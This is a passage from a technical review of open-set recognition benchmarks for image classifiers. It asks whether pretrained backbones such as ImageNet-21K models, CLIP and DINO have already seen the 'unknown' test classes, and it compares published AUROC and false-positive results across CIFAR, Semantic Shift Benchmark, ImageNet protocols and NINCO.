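In another set of experiments, Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, using the whole CIFAR-100 training set and between one and 100 labelled images of each unknown CIFAR-10 class. The score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the known classes.

With a single image per unknown class, R50+ViT-B/16 reached 88.7% without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 98.7% with it. With ten images per class, it reached 95.7% and 99.5%. A classifier that can learn "automobile" from one small photograph must have features in which automobiles already lie close together. Prior exposure to automobiles would produce this clustering, but features that are good for objects in general might also do so.

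The paper describes the 96% result as having no outlier exposure and the 98.7% result as having exposure to one image per class. If pretraining counts as exposure, the 96% result already involved many thousands of images per class.

CLIP gives a clearer example of features that hold more information than a score uses. Fort and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning and compared each image with class names. With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7%, with the same backbone and images. CLIP's web photographs must have included plenty of cars and dogs, so its features could already distinguish these from the known classes, but the score based on the CIFAR-100 names alone captured little of this information.

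### A case without exposure in the same paper

In one of the paper's experiments, pretraining did not include the test's unknown classes, although Fort and colleagues do not present it that way. The task was to recognise bacteria from short DNA sequences. The known classes were ten kinds discovered before 2011, and the test's unknowns were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. Pretraining used unlabelled sequences from the training set and from a validation set, whose unknowns were 60 other kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016.

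On DNA sequences, the AUROC with the Mahalanobis score rose from 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network to 77.5% for the pretrained transformer. With the softmax score, it rose from 65.8% to 73.5%. So a gain of about 13 points is possible without exposure to the test classes. The two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining, and results on DNA may not apply to photographs. Still, this is better evidence that improved features explain the gain than anything else in the paper, including the CIFAR experiments.

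### The DINO comparison

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO backbone, pretrained without labels, to test how much the labels in pretraining mattered. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower than that of the supervised ViT-B/16, so they also stopped fine-tuning the supervised model early, when both models had about 89% accuracy. The AUROC was then 88.8% for DINO and 93.1% for the supervised backbone, a difference they attribute to supervision.

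The two backbones probably differed in pretraining data as well as labels, which makes this comparison less useful as evidence for the cluster hypothesis. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO backbone as pretrained on ImageNet-21K. However, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, describes pretraining on "the ImageNet dataset" without labels, and it uses the same name for the benchmark on which it reports validation accuracy, which is ImageNet-1K. The DINO checkpoint was therefore almost certainly pretrained on images from about 1,000 classes, while the supervised model was pretrained on about 21,000.

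The four-point gap could come from labels, the larger dataset, exposure to a few more classes, or all of these. Fine-tuning may also have put DINO at a disadvantage. In the DINO paper, a ViT-B/16 reaches 91.7% on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning, slightly above the 90.8% of a supervised network with the same architecture. Fort and colleagues got only 89.0% from their DINO model. Their fine-tuning method may have suited the supervised backbone better, in which case the comparison was unfair even though the two were matched on accuracy.

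DINO's 88.8% is still higher than the earlier record of 85%. A good result on this test evidently doesn't require labels in pretraining, though DINO had probably trained on unlabelled photographs of most of the CIFAR-10 classes.

### Is it still an open-set test?

A common reply is that a recogniser faces an open-set problem whenever its own training leaves out the unknown classes, whatever the backbone saw in pretraining. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) argue this explicitly in *LORD*. They divided CIFAR-100 into 60 known classes, 20 background classes for use in training and 20 unknown classes. They pretrained a convolutional backbone, EfficientNet-B4, on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on the known classes, and then trained several kinds of classifier on its features.

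Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ImageNet backbone "already saw all CIFAR-100 classes". If they mean ImageNet-1K, this overstates the overlap, given the count of 61 above. They give three reasons why the test is still open-set.

Their first reason is that the image resolutions differ greatly. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, while a standard 224 × 224 input has about 50,000. This makes the small image harder to recognise, but much of what a backbone learns from large photographs still applies. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* enlarged the CIFAR images and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of an ImageNet-trained Inception v3. The classifier reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on CIFAR-100, although the network itself had no training on CIFAR images. The difference in resolution may weaken the effect of exposure, but it is unlikely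 to remove it.

Koch and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much the backbone forgot. The results of Fort and colleagues are evidence against it. Longer fine-tuning raised ViT-B/16's AUROC from 93.1% to 95.5%. With one example of each unknown class, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of R50+ViT-B/16 from 88.7% to 98.7%, which would be surprising if the backbone had lost most of what it had learned about automobiles and ships. However, fine-tuning also adapts the network to small images, and that benefit might hide some forgetting. EfficientNet-B4 might also forget more than a transformer.

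The last reason is that the final classifier was never exposed to ImageNet. This is true of nearly every system with a pretrained backbone, and it is a weak reason because the classifier works entirely on features, which the backbone's exposure to ImageNet affects.

So Koch and colleagues can call their test open-set. The classifier has no outputs for the 20 unknown classes and the task's training set has no images of them, which is all the usual definition requires. But their reasons don't establish that the result would be the same for classes absent from the backbone's pretraining data.

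### Large photographs and small ones

Under the definition used here, a class counts as exposed if it was in the pretraining data, even if the backbone saw it only in large, sharp photographs. How much the exposure helps probably depends on whether the backbone gives small and large images of the class similar features.

Fine-tuning complicates this. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their backbone on CIFAR-100, it learned to handle small, blurred images, though only of the known classes. This could also help it connect a small automobile with the large automobiles it saw in pretraining. If so, the recogniser would have seen both the unknown class and the unfamiliar type of image before the test, the first in pretraining and the second in fine-tuning. That would fit the plot described above, in which the automobiles got clearly worse scores only after fine-tuning, but so would better adaptation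 to the known classes.

Existing datasets would allow two checks that take little work. In the dataset of Darlow and colleagues, file names link each shrunken image to its ImageNet original. A researcher could measure AUROC on the large photographs, the shrunken copies and the CIFAR-10 images of the same classes, which would change the type of image while keeping the class fixed. The backbone would have trained on many of the ImageNet photographs, so a fair version would also need new photographs.

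The other check would keep the type of image fixed and vary whether the unknown class is in ImageNet-1K. Of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, 61 overlap with ImageNet-1K and 39 don't. A researcher with an ImageNet-1K backbone could train on some CIFAR-100 classes and compare the AUROC for unknown classes from each group. The groups would also differ in difficulty, so this would be weaker evidence than pretraining a second backbone without the unknown classes, but it would take almost no extra work.

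### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run tests of this kind, often without mentioning exposure. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a class project at the University of Arizona, compared three frozen backbones: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-Tiny (a more recent convolutional network) and CLIP's ViT-B/16. Each backbone had a linear probe trained on the first six CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknowns were frog, horse, ship and truck. All four have counterparts in ImageNet-1K, including "sorrel" for horses, but the paper does not discuss this.

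The table shows AUROC in per cent. The energy score combines all the logits by exponentiating them, adding them up and taking the logarithm.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.1 | 65.7 | 84.5 |
| Energy | 64.6 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1 | 49.1 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.6 | 50.9 | 88.0 |

The ResNet-50's distance scores were close to chance, even though its labelled pretraining on ImageNet should favour tight clusters for the four unknown classes. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features are more compact and better clustered than those of the convolutional networks.

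Image size may partly explain the ResNet-50's low scores. The paper lists the network's input as 32 × 32 pixels, whereas CLIP's ViT-B/16 normally takes 224 × 224. If the ResNet received the images at their original size, the conditions were very different from those of its pretraining, and its scores are weak evidence about convolutional networks in general. The comparison also uses only one split of the classes. Still, it suggests that having seen a class in pretraining may help little when the images are of a different type and the backbone isn't adapted to them.

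In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) looks for a different leak in such tests, in which researchers label a class as unknown but leave its images in the data used to fit the detector. The proposed warning sign is that a classifier trained with labels separates the "unknown" class almost perfectly while detectors fitted only on known data do badly. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 backbones pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

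Only one pair triggered the warning, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes and ResNet-50 as the backbone. The labelled classifier reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of two distance scores reached only 63.5%. The same pair did not trigger the warning with the ViT backbone. Balachandran treats the result as a false alarm caused by a hard pair, and concludes that the standard tests are free of this leak. That conclusion covers only the data used to fit the detector. The audit could not have found an effect of exposure by comparing backbones, because all of them were pretrained on ImageNet.

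Papers that consider exposure disagree about whether it affects CIFAR. *CONCLAD* (2024), which describes a method for detecting new classes as they appear over time, leaves out test classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K but makes an exception for CIFAR-100 because the dataset is so popular. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) raises the possibility of leakage when it tests an ImageNet-1K backbone on ImageNet-1K classes, then offers its CIFAR-10 results as reassurance, even though the backbone had already seen most of the CIFAR-10 classes in pretraining.

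ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet-1K, includes tabby cats, borzois and vizslas, and CIFAR-10 has classes for cats and dogs. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) states that the two datasets have no semantic overlap, which is true only if classes have to match by name. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had already applied a stricter standard. It listed the ImageNet-1K classes related to CIFAR-10, including dog breeds, and excluded them from pretraining.

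## Tests built to keep the unknown classes out of the backbone

Some researchers try to make sure the network has never seen the unknown classes. They can train the whole network on the known classes alone, pretrain it on a different kind of photograph, or split ImageNet into known and unknown classes and train only on the known ones. All three options give the network less training data, or less suitable data, than an ordinary ImageNet backbone gets. A lower AUROC on such a test could therefore come from the lack of exposure to the unknown classes or from poorer training.

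### Training from scratch on small images

The oldest open-set tests use datasets small enough that a network can be trained on them from scratch, without a pretrained backbone. Besides the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet splits described earlier, the standard set includes MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), each with six known digits and four unknown ones. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. The usual network has nine convolutional layers, and Vaze and colleagues could train it on one split in two to six hours on a single graphics card.

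The table compares their AUROCs for the maximum logit, after improved training, with those earlier papers reported for the maximum softmax probability. All values are percentages.

| Test | Softmax, earlier reports | Maximum logit, improved training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 83.0 |

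The earlier baseline was badly undertrained, with only 30 passes through the training data. With 100 passes and no other refinements, the softmax score reached 68.9% on TinyImageNet. Switching to the maximum logit added less than a point, and the rest of the gain came from even longer training and the other improvements described earlier. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2% over the same steps.

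The correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC comes from separate runs without these improvements. Those runs used the softmax baseline and two versions of ARPL, a method that learns a point in feature space to represent everything outside each known class. Pooling several datasets probably inflates the figure, since models score high on both measures on MNIST and lower on both on TinyImageNet. But the correlation was still 0.93 on TinyImageNet alone, where only the training recipe changed. It was 0.97 for four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, though four points are very few.

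Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the length of the feature vectors, which is more convincing than their argument from calibration. Once an image is classified correctly, making its feature vector longer can lower the training loss further, because this raises the correct logit relative to the others. When the classifier is uncertain, a long vector increases the loss if the answer is wrong, so training tends to keep the vector short. On the CIFAR-10 split, they found that known and unknown images started with vectors of similar average length, but those of the known images grew much more during training. A stronger classifier should widen this gap, and scoring images by their maximum logit makes use of it.

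A backbone pretrained on the unknown classes might produce long feature vectors for them too, so the close link between accuracy and AUROC may depend partly on training from scratch. This would fit Fort and colleagues' finding that pretrained backbones with similar accuracy had very different AUROCs.

Training from scratch rules out exposure to the unknown classes, but the small tests may not measure how well a network recognizes new classes. In CIFAR+10, the known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown ones might include bee, porcupine and baby. A network could do well by noticing fur or a different kind of background. Vaze and colleagues also point out that a few known classes don't define what counts as a new one. For a network trained only on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, a poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds but known if they are species.

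The networks also gain a lot from related images that do not show the unknown classes. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, added other CIFAR-100 classes to the training data as negatives, which are examples of things to reject, and gave the network one extra output for all of them. None of the negatives came from the test's unknown classes. With the softmax score, AUROC rose from 93.7% to 97.9% on CIFAR+10 and from 91.6% to 98.4% on CIFAR+50. The comparison with a pretrained backbone is loose, because pretraining doesn't teach a network to reject anything, but the result shows how much general familiarity with a type of image might contribute.

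### Pretraining on scenes instead of objects

Vaze and colleagues introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in the same paper to define unknown classes more clearly. It includes a part based on ImageNet and three fine-grained datasets: CUB (birds), Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. The classes in each fine-grained dataset are variants of one kind of thing, so a network that has learned 100 bird species has a fair chance of learning what separates one species from another.

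CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so researchers normally start from an ImageNet backbone. Vaze and colleagues rejected this because ImageNet has classes that overlap with all three datasets. They instead used a ResNet-50 pretrained on Places, a database of scene photographs. It was pretrained with MoCo v2, a self-supervised method that trains the network to tell each photograph from the others. They then trained the network on the known classes for 600 epochs, or passes through the data.

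They divided the unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones. For birds, they used CUB's labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. If m_i is the vector of how often each attribute appears in species i, the similarity of two species is

s(i, j) = (m_i · m_j) ÷ (‖m_i‖ ‖m_j‖).

An unknown species counts as harder the more similar it is to the closest known species. The test uses the set of known species, out of a million sampled, that gave the hardest unknowns.

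The other two datasets use class names to determine how hard an unknown class is. A hard unknown car might differ from a known one only in its model year, while an easy one shares the manufacturer but is a different model. An easy unknown aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no known classes, and the hardest ones are variants within a known family, such as the A330-200 when the A330-300 is known. There was also a medium level, which the results below combine with the hard one.

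The table gives the area under the OSCR curve as a percentage. The curve plots the share of known images that the network both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. Unlike AUROC, this area cannot exceed the accuracy on the known classes.

| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes, easy / hard | Maximum logit, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
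| CUB birds | 100 | 32 / 68 | 79.8 / 73.1 | 76.0 / 69.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 / 22 | 92.2 / 81.1 | 92.8 / 82.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 86.8 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 74.9 |

With the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC for birds was 88.3% when the unknown classes were easy and 79.3% when they were hard. For aircraft, it was 90.7% and 82.3%. The same network produced both figures in each pair, so these gaps of eight or nine points come entirely from the choice of unknown classes.

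Pretraining on Places probably doesn't keep the unknown cars and aircraft out of the backbone. The dataset's scene types include airfields, hangars, car parks and car showrooms, and photographs of these places usually show the vehicles, very likely including some of the unknown models and variants. Images count as exposure even when they are unlabelled. Vaze and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Birds are less of a concern because they are usually absent from photographs of scenes, or too small to identify.

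This exposure may not help much. MoCo v2 uses no labels, and the label would have been "airfield" anyway. A network can distinguish airfield photographs by the buildings or the sky without learning what separates two versions of an Airbus. But MoCo v2 trains on crops of photographs, and some crops will show mostly an aircraft. The benchmark's results can't show whether the exposure helps, because the bird, car and aircraft datasets differ in too many other ways.

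ImageNet-1K has broad classes such as "airliner" and "sports car", but no separate classes for the variants and models in these datasets. If labelled pretraining pulls each class into a tight cluster, it should pull different airliners together, which could make an unknown variant harder to reject. An ImageNet backbone might still do better here because it has learned more about vehicles in general. Excluding ImageNet is a sensible precaution, but the exposure it avoids would not necessarily have raised the AUROC.

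### Dividing ImageNet into known and unknown classes

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) built three tests from ImageNet-1K classes, using ImageNet's WordNet hierarchy. The tests have many classes and full-sized photographs, and their known and unknown images come from the same source.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
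|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 things other than animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same groups | 164 from the same groups |

Methods that need examples to reject can train on the negative classes, while the unknown classes appear only in the test. Rejection should be easiest in P1, since a teapot looks little like a dog, but telling the known classes apart should be hardest. In P3, rejection should be hardest and telling the known classes apart easiest. P2 has only about 29,000 training images of known classes, which makes it convenient for tuning.

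These protocols keep the unknown classes out only if the network starts from random weights, because a standard ImageNet-1K checkpoint was trained on all of them. Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs but do not state its starting weights. Their accuracies suggest that the weights were random. Their plain classifier reached 67.8%, 68.3% and 77.7% on P1, P2 and P3. Van den Bergh and colleagues, who state that they trained from scratch to prevent leakage from pretraining, got 77.4%, 74.0% and 85.7% with the same architecture and number of epochs. A network pretrained on labelled images of every class should have beaten these figures, but Palechor and colleagues' results were six to ten points lower.

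Palechor and colleagues compared the plain classifier with two that were also trained on negatives. Both were better at rejecting new images of the negative classes, but the advantage mostly disappeared on unknown classes that had not appeared in training. With the threshold set to accept 10% of unknown images, one of the two, entropic open-set training (a close variant of outlier exposure), raised the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled from 54.9% to 66.7% on P1, but only from 44.3% to 47.6% on P2 and from 54.0% to 56.8% on P3.

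Even the gain on P1 depends on when training stops. After 20 epochs instead of 120, the plain classifier had almost the same accuracy on the known classes (66.7%), but it accepted and correctly labelled 66.4% of known images at that threshold. The extra 100 epochs made rejection much worse but barely changed accuracy, which the correlation on the small tests would not predict.

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, extended the comparison to three training methods and five scoring methods. They too found that most combinations worked well on negative classes and poorly on unknown ones, especially in the harder conditions. Having seen a class before clearly made it easier to reject, but this exposure was stronger than a backbone's exposure during pretraining, because the network had been trained to reject the negative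 classes.

The 2026 study by van den Bergh and colleagues gives the fullest results on these protocols. The table shows the plain classifier's results in per cent. GHOST fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class, then scores an image by dividing its top logit by the image's distance from the mean of the predicted class.

| Protocol | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, GHOST |
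|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| P2 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| P3 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 |

An AUROC of 99% is therefore possible on full-sized photographs with no exposure, provided that the unknown classes are different enough, so a similar figure from a pretrained backbone is not by itself a sign of exposure. In the table, P3 has the highest accuracy but a much lower AUROC than P1. Accuracy may predict which of two networks will do better against the same unknown classes, but it doesn't predict how hard a different set will be.

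### Why negatives help on small tests and hurt on large ones

Van den Bergh and colleagues studied how training methods interact with scoring rules. Without negatives, a better scoring rule improved results by about the same amount however they had trained the network. Scoring rules that use the length of the feature vector, such as the maximum logit and GHOST, generally did best on the ImageNet protocols.

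Training on negatives with outlier exposure improved every score on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, but it lowered the AUROC with GHOST from 88.9% to 85.9% on P2 and from 88.6% to 87.8% on P3. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute these drops to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure encourages short feature vectors for negatives. If the negatives look like some of the known classes, as different breeds of hunting dog do, the vectors of those known classes shrink too, and a score that relies on vector length will reject them.

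The same effect appeared with handwriting. The known classes were the ten digits, the negatives were the letters a to m, and the unknowns were n to z. Handwritten "i" and "l" can look just like a 1. Depending on the score, a network trained with outlier exposure accepted and correctly labelled 66% to 87% of the 1s at the chosen threshold, compared with 94% to 98% for plain training. A simple alternative, giving the negatives their own output, avoids the collapse because the network then needs long vectors to recognise negatives confidently. With GHOST, this alternative raised the AUROC to 90.3% on P2 and 89.4% on P3.

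The length of feature vectors could complicate comparisons of exposed and unexposed backbones. PostMax, another score in the study, comes from earlier work that found longer vectors for unknown images on large datasets, the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. If pretraining changes vector length, exposure may affect a score that relies on length quite differently from one that ignores it. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small tests with negatives do not predict results at large scale, so an exposure effect measured on CIFAR may differ in size on ImageNet.

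### The same test with and without pretraining

The table roughly compares the AUROCs, in per cent, of pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. The pretrained results are those of Fort and colleagues and of Bhatti and colleagues from the previous section, and the from-scratch results come from Vaze and colleagues.

| Known and unknown classes | From scratch | Pretrained | What else differs |
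|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 77.7 (ResNet-50, maximum logit) | 81.2 (BiT-M R50x1, softmax) | score, training recipe, details of the network |
| Six and four CIFAR-10 classes | 93.6 (nine-layer network, maximum logit) | 88.0 (frozen CLIP, nearest neighbours) | network, score, class splits, full training against a linear probe |

The two networks in the first pair have similar designs. One was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes all ten unknown classes, but it scored only 3.5 points higher than the other. Vaze and colleagues also tested a stronger network that another group had trained on CIFAR-100 alone, and it reached 83.2%, higher than the pretrained network. Exposure to the unknown classes evidently adds little here, or the BiT network uses it poorly.

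The second pair supports the same conclusion. CLIP's training data almost certainly included many frogs, horses, ships and trucks, yet a tiny network trained only on the six known classes did better. This evidence is weaker because the tiny network could adapt all its weights to small images while CLIP's stayed fixed, and because the CLIP result comes from a single split.

Neither pair includes the pretrained transformers that reached about 96% on the CIFAR-100 test, which are the hardest to match with a model trained from scratch. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained a Swin-B transformer from scratch on P2, it did worse overall than the ResNet-50, probably because transformers need more data than the protocol provides. A pretrained transformer would therefore probably outperform one trained from scratch by a large margin even if exposure to the unknown classes made no difference.

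Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) provide a closer comparison in *SpHOR*, using the bird, car and aircraft splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They could not obtain the Places weights, so they trained ResNet-50s from ImageNet weights and from random weights. The ImageNet runs bring back the overlap that the benchmark was designed to avoid, but both sets of runs use the same classes, architecture and scoring rules.

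Bahavan and colleagues report that the AUROC of ordinary methods dropped by up to 20 to 30 points without pretraining, far more than in the CIFAR pairs. Most of this drop need not come from losing exposure to the unknown classes, because with about 30 photographs per bird species, a network trained from random weights will struggle to learn good features even for the known birds. They also report that their own method, which places the known classes in separate directions in feature space, remained competitive from scratch. If so, a better training method can recover some of the loss, and that part is unlikely to be due to exposure.

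The ImageNet protocols would allow a fairer test. A researcher could pretrain one backbone on all 1,000 classes and another on the 836 that remain after removing P3's unknown classes, then train both on the same known classes. Both backbones would have learned from a large and varied set of photographs, so a difference in AUROC would be much better evidence about the effect of exposure to the unknown classes than any comparison with a backbone that starts from random weights.

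## ImageNet-21K backbones tested on ImageNet-21K classes

When a classifier's known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, researchers usually take the unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet-21K, which has some 20,000 more classes with the same kind of photographs and labels. But many of the strongest ImageNet-1K classifiers had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K before they were fine-tuned on the 1,000 known classes, so during pretraining they had a separate output for each unknown class in the test.

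Exposure to the unknown classes is more direct here than in the CIFAR tests, because the unknown images come from the pretraining database itself. ImageNet-21K has no official test set, so a backbone pretrained on all of it has probably trained on the same photographs it must later reject.

### The ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues took the unknown classes for their ImageNet test from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the database with about 11,000 classes. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "vertebrate". If d(u, c) is the length of the path between an unknown class u and a known class c, the distance of u from the known classes as a whole is

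D(u) = Σ d(u, c), summed over all 1,000 known classes c.

They sorted the candidates by D and chose 1,000 distant classes as easy unknowns and 1,000 close ones as hard unknowns, with 50,000 images in each set. D is the sum of a class's distances to all the known classes, so a class can count as easy even if one known class is almost identical to it.

Vaze and colleagues then tested VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet models trained only on ImageNet-1K, along with the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Across all these models, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones, weaker than on the small datasets. They attributed the weaker correlation to the variety of architectures. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was at least 0.99 for both hard and easy unknowns.

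The ViT did better on both splits than its accuracy predicted. Vaze and colleagues say it benefited from pretraining on classes in the "unseen" splits before it was fine-tuned on the known classes. The experiment doesn't show that this exposure caused the advantage, because it includes no ViT trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The MLP-Mixer was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the paper mentions no similar advantage for it.

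### Known objects in the unknown images

Many of the benchmark's unknown images show objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers. Excluding unclear cases, 53.4% of the easy unknown images and 41.6% of the hard ones contained an object from a known class.

Some unknown classes overlap with known ones. "Rainbow lorikeet", for example, counts as unknown although "lorikeet" is a known class. ImageNet's class hierarchy does not reveal every overlap. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the hierarchy, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds. In other images, a known object happens to appear beside the unknown one, such as a plate next to a table knife.

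This is a different fault from exposure, but it makes exposure harder to measure. Suppose that a share p of the "unknown" images contain known objects and get the same scores as ordinary known images. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only

1 − p/2,

or about 73% on the easy split. Vaze and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 78.7% there with the maximum logit, so many of these images must score lower than ordinary known images, perhaps because the known object is small or in the background. A stronger network would recognise more of these objects and lose AUROC for doing so. That could be another reason for the weak correlation on the easy split.

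The effect on an exposed backbone could raise or lower its score. If it recognises lorikeets well, it will lose points for accepting a rainbow lorikeet as a lorikeet. But pretraining on ImageNet-21K also trained it to separate "rainbow lorikeet" from "lorikeet", so it might wrongly reject the bird, which the test would count as correct.

### NINCO: 55 exposed classes and nine unexposed ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image for objects from ImageNet-1K classes. The images for more than half of the classes come from a collection of wildlife photographs, and those for only one class come from ImageNet-21K. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has therefore probably trained on few of the test images, though it may have trained on most of the classes.

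An appendix to the paper separates the 55 classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K from the nine that don't. The table gives false positive rates at 95% for four architectures, each with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The rates are averaged over the classes in each group, and lower is better. "Absent" and "present" refer to whether the unknown classes are in ImageNet-21K.

| Backbone | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax, absent | Softmax, present | Mahalanobis, absent | Mahalanobis, present |
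|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 56.5 | 51.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| ViT-B | no | 70.0 | 69.4 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 61.4 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 74.1 | 63.2 | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 66.3 | 48.6 | 40.1 | 66.5 |
| SwinV2-B | no | 72.4 | 69.5 | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| BiT-M | yes | 69.7 | 67.5 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| BiT-S | no | 74.2 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 83.6 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues report that most models and methods do better on the classes present in ImageNet-21K than on the absent ones. With the softmax score, this is true of all nine backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K alone, but also of 11 of the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, whose training data included neither group. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the classes themselves.

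The pattern reverses with the Mahalanobis score, so which group of classes is harder depends on the score used. Seven of the nine pretrained backbones did worse on the exposed classes, as did 11 of the 12 networks without pretraining.

Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution with this comparison because the groups differ in size and difficulty. In the group of nine classes, one class going from fully rejected to fully accepted would move the average by 11 points, compared with less than two in the group of 55. Acceptance rates do vary almost from one extreme to the other. The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts, but rejected almost all images from some other classes.

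### What pretraining adds in each group

Comparing each pretrained backbone with its counterpart trained only on ImageNet-1K partly removes this difficulty problem, because both networks are tested on the same classes. The appendix has results for seven such pairs: the four above, DeiT3-B at two image sizes, and EfficientNetV2-M. The table shows the average drop in false positive rate with ImageNet-21K pretraining, in percentage points, calculated from these seven pairs. Relative Mahalanobis corrects the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an image is compared with the training data as a whole.

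| Score | Fall on the nine absent classes | Fall on the 55 present classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Maximum logit | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.0 | 14.1 |

The first two scores gained far more on exposed classes, which is the pattern an exposure effect would produce. The softmax score did so in all seven pairs. The Mahalanobis score gained more on the *unexposed* classes in six of the seven. This fits poorly with the cluster hypothesis, since a distance-based score should benefit most from tight clusters.

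Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed no substantial difference between the two groups in how pretraining changed the results. That is a fair reading of all the scores together, but it misses these opposite patterns. But the patterns may not hold in a larger test. All seven pairs use the same nine unexposed classes, so if those classes happen to suit the Mahalanobis score, they will suit it in every pair. The two networks in a pair may also differ in details of their training.

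It is much clearer that pretraining helps with classes it did not include. On the nine absent classes, the best combination without pretraining had a false positive rate of 49.2%, while a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 27.5% with ViM, a score that combines features and logits. (The paper's text describes the ViT with the Mahalanobis score as best on both groups, but its table lists 31.7% for that combination on the absent classes.) On the exposed classes, the best results were 54.3% without pretraining and 26.8% with it. Pretraining can therefore lower the false positive rate by more than 20 points without exposure to the unknown classes, which supports the better-features hypothesis, though only on nine classes.

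The main results also suggest that pretraining improves features in ways that accuracy does not capture. With the softmax score, false positive rates fell roughly as accuracy rose. When Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the best score for each network, that relation disappeared, and networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well. BiT-M with ViM clearly beat all of them, despite a modest accuracy of 82%.

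The type of pretraining also matters: as in the CIFAR experiments, backbones with the same exposure gave very different results. DeiT3-B and ViT-B were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and DeiT3-B was slightly more accurate on the known classes (86.7% against 86.0%). But with the Mahalanobis score, DeiT3-B accepted 55.7% of images from the exposed classes as known, about twice ViT-B's 26.8%.

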